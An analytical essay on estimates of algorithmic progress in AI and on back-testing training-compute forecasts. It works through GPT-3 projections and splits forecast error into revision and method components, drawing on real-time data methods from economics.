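All these estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without particular improvements. To reach one level of performance, the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much.

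A single invention can look like several if its benefit grows with scale. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed for small training runs by a factor of 10 and for large ones by a factor of 100. As developers move from small runs to large ones, an analyst who compares the new design with the old one will measure a further tenfold gain, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime.

Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the experiments imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. This multiplies a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. For small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total could be only 20-fold.

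Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap between their total and the 22,000-fold estimate at 6.5-fold. But they treat 22,000 as the gain since 2012, whereas Ho and colleagues' extrapolation starts in 2014. Compounded over equal periods, the two annual rates give totals that differ by a factor of about 28, so the experiments explain less of the earlier estimate than the 6.5-fold gap suggests. The experiments are also about five orders of magnitude smaller than the largest runs they are meant to explain, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference.

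Nearly all of the reconstructed gain came from changes made after 2016, so even a perfect measurement of progress up to that year would not have included them.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al.) found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores on a science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. These prices are for running models and also reflect competition and cheaper chips, but they suggest that efficiency improves fastest on tasks that models have only just learned to do.

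| Source | Date public | What it covers | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 2013 | Optimisation programs on fixed hardware | About 12 months | 2-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2020 | Translation, 2014–2017 | 6 months | 3.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
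| Gundlach and colleagues | 2025, since revised | Language models, extrapolated from small runs, 2012–2023 | 11 months | 2.1-fold |

### The weak input in Cotra's forecast

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a widely read forecast known as Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and it estimated when developers could afford that much. Its central estimate for that date was the early 2050s.

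Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She made little use of Grace's report because it predated most of the deep learning boom, and cited only a colleague's summary that its results fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate of progress than the one for image recognition because, she reasoned, researchers can improve directly on a well-defined test but not on a task that no AI can yet do.

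In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander names the estimate of algorithmic progress as the largest error in Cotra's forecast. He draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecast with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by 14 and the second by 59,000.

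Hernandez and Brown's own rate is 68% a year, or 181-fold over ten years. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's downward adjustment therefore accounts for about 30% of the error, and the slow rate for image recognition for the rest.

Alexander says that rate was slow because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a 2022 image-recognition study that used a statistical model found a halving time of nine months. Cotra also had evidence of faster progress, since the paper she relied on included the six-month figure for translation and an argument that its main result was too low.

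The effect on the whole forecast is less clear. Alexander gives growth in effective compute as 3.6-fold a year in the forecast and 10.7-fold in reality, so the error in algorithmic progress would explain about three-quarters of the gap. But *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be Crox's comparison, gives 2.5-fold in a later model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's, and 12-fold in reality. With those totals, the same error would explain only about half of the gap.

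Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. However, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* also lowers the compute required from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP. At 12-fold growth a year, that change alone brings the date forward by nearly four years.

### Why the newer rate may change too

Epoch AI's threefold rate is no more settled than Cotra's figure was. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study's 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that relaxing this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

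Other recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached a given level of capability with the least training compute, and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Ho's own best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Both estimates include training after the main run on text, which the 2024 study left out.

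Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of the data used to train small models comes from larger ones, but analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model. One small model had 97% of a larger model's capabilities and used 3% of the larger model's training compute, but this was possible only because the larger model had already been trained.

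*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three halving times of six to eight months. Their similarity doesn't establish the rate of algorithmic progress, because one is for training language models, one is for running them, and one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grows 7.6-fold a year with Gundlach and colleagues' rate for algorithms and 36-fold with Ho's guess. If training runs stopped growing, most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured would stop too. Forecasters who treat algorithms and compute as separate trends would miss this.

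## Testing a forecast on the reconstructed data

The language model GPT-3 is a convenient test target because OpenAI described it in May 2020, more than three years after the later cutoff, and published its training compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, multiplies 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens of text and by 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The result is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. This count leaves out attention operations, which typically add less than 10%.

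The test has five steps:

1. Fit the forecasting method to the vintage.
2. Project it to the date of the outcome.
3. Choose which later vintage counts as the outcome.
4. Repeat the first two steps with today's data, cut off at the same date.
5. Compare the two forecasts with the outcome and with each other.

The analyst should choose the method and the outcome to forecast before calculating anything. There are so many reasonable choices that one of them will usually produce an accurate forecast by luck.

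### Splitting the error

These forecasts can miss by factors of thousands or millions, so it is easiest to measure errors in base-10 logarithms, where 1 means a factor of ten:

outcome − vintage forecast = (outcome − forecast from today's data) + (forecast from today's data − vintage forecast)

The left side is the total error, or how far a forecaster of the day would have missed. The first term on the right is the error that remains with today's data. It comes from faults in the method, real changes in the trend after the cutoff, and chance. The second term is the error due to revisions of the data, including corrected figures, systems added since, and changed definitions. A pseudo-real-time test measures only the first term. The two terms can have opposite signs, so better data can produce a worse forecast.

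### Five projections of GPT-3

The simplest method works out the doubling time between two systems and continues at that rate:

projection = latest compute × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

In September 2016, the research run of GNMT, Google's translation system, used 2.4 petaflop/s-days, or 2.07 × 10^20 FLOP. Training compute had doubled every 5.5 months since AlexNet. GPT-3 came 44 months after GNMT, enough time for eight more doublings, so its projected training compute is 2.07 × 10^20 × 256, or 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

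The table applies the same formula to five starting points. The first uses the trend that later researchers worked out for the years before 2010, and the others use the reconstructed series for 2012 to 2016.

| Starting point | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling time (months) | Months to May 2020 | Projection (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-2010 backcast, January 2010 | 2 × 10^14 | 21.3 | 124 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 28 million times too low |
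| Deep Speech 2, December 2015 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 6.8 | 53 | 5.8 × 10^21 | 54 times too low |
| GNMT, research run, September 2016 | 2.07 × 10^20 | 5.5 | 44 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 6 times too low |
| Neural Architecture Search, November 2016 | 1.73 × 10^21 | 4.2 | 42 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 6 times too high |
| GNMT with OpenAI's adjustment, September 2016 | 6.83 × 10^21 | 3.5 | 44 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 130 times too high |

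The first row contains nothing from a true vintage, because nobody had compiled that trend in 2010.

Deep Speech 2 is the best candidate for a data point available at the time, because *Deep Speech 2* (2015) gives a rough total of "tens of exaFLOPs" for training a single model. It also reports a sustained speed of about 50 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 16 graphics processors. That is about half their peak speed, which supports the 50% utilisation in OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI calculated the exact figure of 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP later. A forecaster who read "tens of exaFLOPs" as 2 × 10^19 FLOP would have projected 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

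The hardware inputs for GNMT were public too. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports 96 K80 processors, about six days of basic training and three of refinement. In *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), the competing translation company SYSTRAN contrasted those processors, at about $250,000, with the single $2,500 card it used for most of its own training. SYSTRAN counted a week of training for GNMT instead of nine days. Counting only the six days of basic training would lower the projection to 2.5 × 10^22.

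OpenAI's adjustment for the production version is harder to assign to a vintage. The Google paper gives the amount of production data as 100 to 1,000 times that in the public collections. For the research run, it describes about 2 million basic training steps of 128 examples each on 36 million sentence pairs. That makes about seven passes through the data, not far from the ten that OpenAI assumed. But OpenAI's production estimate depends on a single pass, and the paper's account of training on the production data mentions only "more steps". The adjusted row therefore stays out of the 2016 vintage.

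The Neural Architecture Search row is provisional because its figure for operations per network comes from OpenAI instead of Zoph and Le. OpenAI's hardware estimate can't replace that figure, because the chip type and running time were missing until *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) appeared in July 2017, about seven months too late. That paper also gives the product of 800 processors and 28 days as 22,400 GPU-hours instead of GPU-days, so anyone who copied the figure would underestimate the compute by a factor of 24.

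### How one revision changes the forecast

Epoch AI's current figure for GNMT is 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which includes OpenAI's adjustment. With that figure, the line from AlexNet to GNMT gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP for May 2020. The error of the forecast based on the research run then splits as follows:

23.50 − 22.72 = (23.50 − 25.60) + (25.60 − 22.72)

0.78 = −2.10 + 2.88

A forecast made in 2016 would have been too low by a factor of six. The pseudo-real-time test, which applies the same method to today's data, gives a forecast that is too high by a factor of about 130, so revisions to the data have raised the forecast about 750-fold. An analyst who ran only that test would conclude that extending the trend led to large overestimates, when the data available in 2016 gave a fairly close forecast that was slightly low.

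The revision has such a large effect because the latest system enters the calculation twice, once as the starting level and once in the growth rate:

projection = latest compute × (latest compute ÷ earliest compute)^(months ahead ÷ months observed)

The exponent here is 44 ÷ 48, or 0.92, so the projection raises any error in the latest figure to the power 1.92. A twofold error becomes nearly fourfold, and a 32-fold adjustment becomes nearly 800-fold.

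Whether growth sped up or slowed down after 2016 also depends on which GNMT figure is used. With the research-run figure, the doubling time for compute fell from 5.5 months before GNMT to 4.2 months between GNMT and GPT-3. With the adjusted figure, it rose from 3.5 months to 8.0.

### Which figure counts as the outcome

The choice of compute estimate hardly matters for GPT-3, since Epoch AI also uses about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It matters much more for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017. Extending the GNMT research trend by 13 months gives a forecast of 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The figure implied by OpenAI's 2018 chart, 1.4 × 10^23, is 130 times higher. Epoch AI's current estimate is 6.5 × 10^20, which the forecast exceeds by a factor of only 1.6, but that estimate apparently leaves out the practice games.

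Croushore argues that nobody should expect forecasters to foresee redefinitions. In 2008, for example, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis was considering counting research and development as investment from 2013, which would probably raise measured output, but no sensible forecaster would have adjusted for that five years ahead. He recommends judging forecasts against early releases, or against the last vintage before a redefinition. The choice of vintage can change the result in economics as well. In *Improving Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) corrected forecasts for bias and found that this significantly reduced error only when the target was the most recent vintage.

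Under Croushore's rule, the 2018 figure is the one to use for AlphaGo Zero, and the forecast fails badly against it. But the outcome should also follow the same definition as the forecaster's series. The practice games should count if that series includes every network trained in an architecture search, but might reasonably be left out if it tracks individual training runs.

### Typical systems, start dates and fitted lines

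GPT-3 was the largest system of its time, so a trend for typical systems should fall short of its compute. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line for 2010 to 2016 reaches 3 × 10^18 FLOP at the start of 2016 and doubles every 5.3 months. Extended to May 2020, it gives 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. But the projection is within a factor of two for a typical system, which their later trend for regular-scale systems puts at about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP on that date.

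The start date makes little difference, at least when the GNMT research run is the endpoint. Starting from AlexNet in 2012 gives 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP, starting from the image network VGG in 2014 gives 7.0 × 10^22, and starting from Cireşan and colleagues' digit network of March 2010 gives 5.6 × 10^22.

Fitting a line through all the systems makes more difference. The table extends the regression lines from the reconstructed 2012–2016 series to May 2020.

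| Systems in the fit | Projection (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four systems up to December 2015 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 140 times too low |
| Six, without Neural Architecture Search, Xception on ImageNet | 5.9 × 10^21 | 53 times too low |
| Six, without Neural Architecture Search, Xception on JFT | 3.0 × 10^22 | 10 times too low |
| All seven, research GNMT, Xception on JFT | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 times too low |
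| All seven, adjusted GNMT, Xception on JFT | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2 times too high |

The last two rows differ only in the GNMT figure, which changes the projection by a factor of 5.7. When the trend was drawn through just two endpoints, the same revision changed the forecast by a factor of about 750. Regression is much safer when individual figures are doubtful, because GNMT is only one of the seven points fitted and the other systems from late 2016 limit its effect on the slope.

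Revision matters even less for the line that ends in 2015. If we use Sevilla and colleagues' projection as the forecast from later data, revision accounts for 0.09 of the total error of 2.16, and the other 2.07 remains. The two forecasts agree partly by accident, because the vintage line is about seven times higher than the projection at the start of 2016 but rises more slowly, and these differences nearly cancel by 2020.

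A projection can also be accurate by accident. The cruder estimate for Neural Architecture Search, 8.6 petaflop/s-days with a doubling time of 4.7 months, gives a projection of 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, within 20% of GPT-3's training compute. But that estimate uses one unusual network to represent 12,800 others, so the projection's accuracy is no reason to trust the data behind it.

### When the series did not exist

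The narrow information set for 2010 contains no training compute data, so the error split has no vintage forecast to use. An analyst can leave training compute out, use a substitute or widen the range.

Leaving out a trend that nobody had measured is the cleanest choice for the narrow set. The test then covers only what forecasters could look up, such as computing prices and performance scores. Forecasters get neither credit nor blame for the unmeasured trend, but the test also can't show whether they should have looked for it.

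A substitute has to come from sources of the time. The digit network of March 2010 used about 10^16 FLOP, and Moravec's chart of the computers available to AI researchers rose 1,000-fold in the 1990s. Growth at that rate from the digit network's level gives about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP for May 2020, which is still 28,000 times too low but 1,000 times closer than the backcast. The chart's average growth since 1960 gives only 6 × 10^16. Using the substitute therefore requires choosing which period of the chart to extrapolate, and someone who knows what happened after 2010 will be drawn to the steeper part.

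A forecaster who widens the range needs a basis for choosing the width. The 95% interval around the backcast's doubling time runs from 17 to 29 months, which gives projections of 4 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was 10 million times the top of that range. The interval measures how well one steady trend fits the past and doesn't allow for a change in the trend. Disagreement between substitutes is a better guide to the width, although in 2010 even a range from 6 × 10^16 to 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP would have been far too low.

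The same approach works better for 2016. Dally's slide comparing pairs of systems implied a doubling time of nine months for image networks and 3.6 months for speech systems. Extrapolating at those rates from Deep Speech 2's 2 × 10^19 FLOP gives a range of 1.2 × 10^21 to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which includes GPT-3's training compute. The top of that range is more than 400 times the bottom, so it isn't much use for planning, but it reflects what the published numbers could support.

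I would use the first approach for the narrow set and a substitute with a widened range for the wider one.

### Which vintages to fit

Even a forecaster who uses only data available at the time must choose between old and new figures for past periods. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting*, tested this choice with a model that estimates US output growth in the current quarter from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales. They fitted the model to data from 1980 onwards and forecast the 32 quarters from 1990 to 1997. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, measured against the January 1999 output figures.

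| Data used to fit the model | Error |
|---|---|
| Monthly indicators as they stood in each past quarter, first official output figures | 1.40 |
| The same indicators, latest output figures available at the time of the forecast | 1.62 |
| Latest figures available at the time of the forecast for everything | 1.71 |
| Data of January 1999 for everything | 1.86 |
| Blue Chip consensus of professional forecasters, for comparison | 1.48 |

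Most forecasters use the method in the third row, which mixes corrected and raw figures. The method in the first row pairs each quarter's output with the data a forecaster could have seen in that quarter, so the model learns the relationship it will use to forecast. First output figures also work better than revised ones because revisions that nobody can predict only add noise to the fit.

The pseudo-real-time test in the fourth row makes the best method look much worse than it was. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* warns that errors can instead look deceptively low on the latest data. Nobody can predict the direction of the bias in advance.

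For AI, the equivalent of the first row is to enter each system's compute as a reader could have estimated it when the system appeared, which avoids the same mixture of corrected and raw figures. The warning about explanatory data matters more when a forecaster uses training compute to predict something else, such as a test score, than when the forecaster fits a simple trend, where the only explanatory variable is the date.

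Koenig and colleagues' case for using first figures assumes that revisions are unpredictable. They found no sign that the three monthly indicators predicted revisions to output, but when they added the first output figure, the result fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.055). Redefinitions are a separate problem because they can change the relationship being estimated. Koenig and colleagues suggest testing for a break and adding a correction to the equation if there is one. Seven AI systems provide too little data for that, so the analyst has to hold the definition of training compute fixed instead.

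### Epoch AI's test

In 2024, Epoch AI checked how well data from before GPT-3 would have predicted the largest models that followed. Between 2010 and June 2020, training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9 a year for frontier models (5.9 to 8.0). Epoch AI concluded that a projection from these rates would have been much less certain than one from its full data, but still reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

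Starting from 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, the two rates give 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. For Gemini Ultra in December 2023, they give 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates, 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, fall inside these ranges.

This is a pseudo-real-time test, because Epoch AI cut off its 2024 database at June 2020. The test therefore used compute estimates that nobody had made by then, later citations, and a new definition of a frontier model. Epoch AI also estimated both outcomes itself.

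Someone forecasting in June 2020 could have used OpenAI's published doubling time of 3.4 months, which gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4, about 15 times too high. The total error is −1.19 in log10 units. With Epoch AI's frontier rate as the later data, −0.64 of this comes from revision and −0.55 remains. The later data improve the forecast here, but much of the improvement may come from newer systems rather than corrections to older data, since OpenAI's trend used data only up to 2017.

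### Whether two dates are enough

Two cutoff dates are too few to judge a forecasting method. The GPT-3 projections above aren't separate tests, because they all share one outcome. If OpenAI had trained a model a tenth of the size, the forecast from the GNMT research run would have been slightly too high and the one from Neural Architecture Search 56 times too high. Even 20 forecasts can be too few. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* reports that measures of accuracy can depend on the data vintage when they cover only five years of quarterly forecasts.

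The objection applies to the total error and to the part that remains with today's data, since both depend on what happened next. It doesn't apply to the revision term, which compares two forecasts made by the same method for the same date, so the outcome cancels out. One cutoff is therefore enough to show how far later data move a particular forecast, and repeating the calculation with different methods gives a range. For forecasts of GPT-3 from the reconstructed data, the revision ranges from 0.09 orders of magnitude for the line through the systems up to 2015 to 2.88 for the line from AlexNet to GNMT. Another method could give a revision outside this range.

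Repeating the test with a cutoff at the end of every year would add only limited evidence. Before late 2014, the reconstructed series contains only AlexNet, and a growth rate can't be calculated from one system. Later cutoffs would reuse most of the same systems, so their errors would tend to be correlated.
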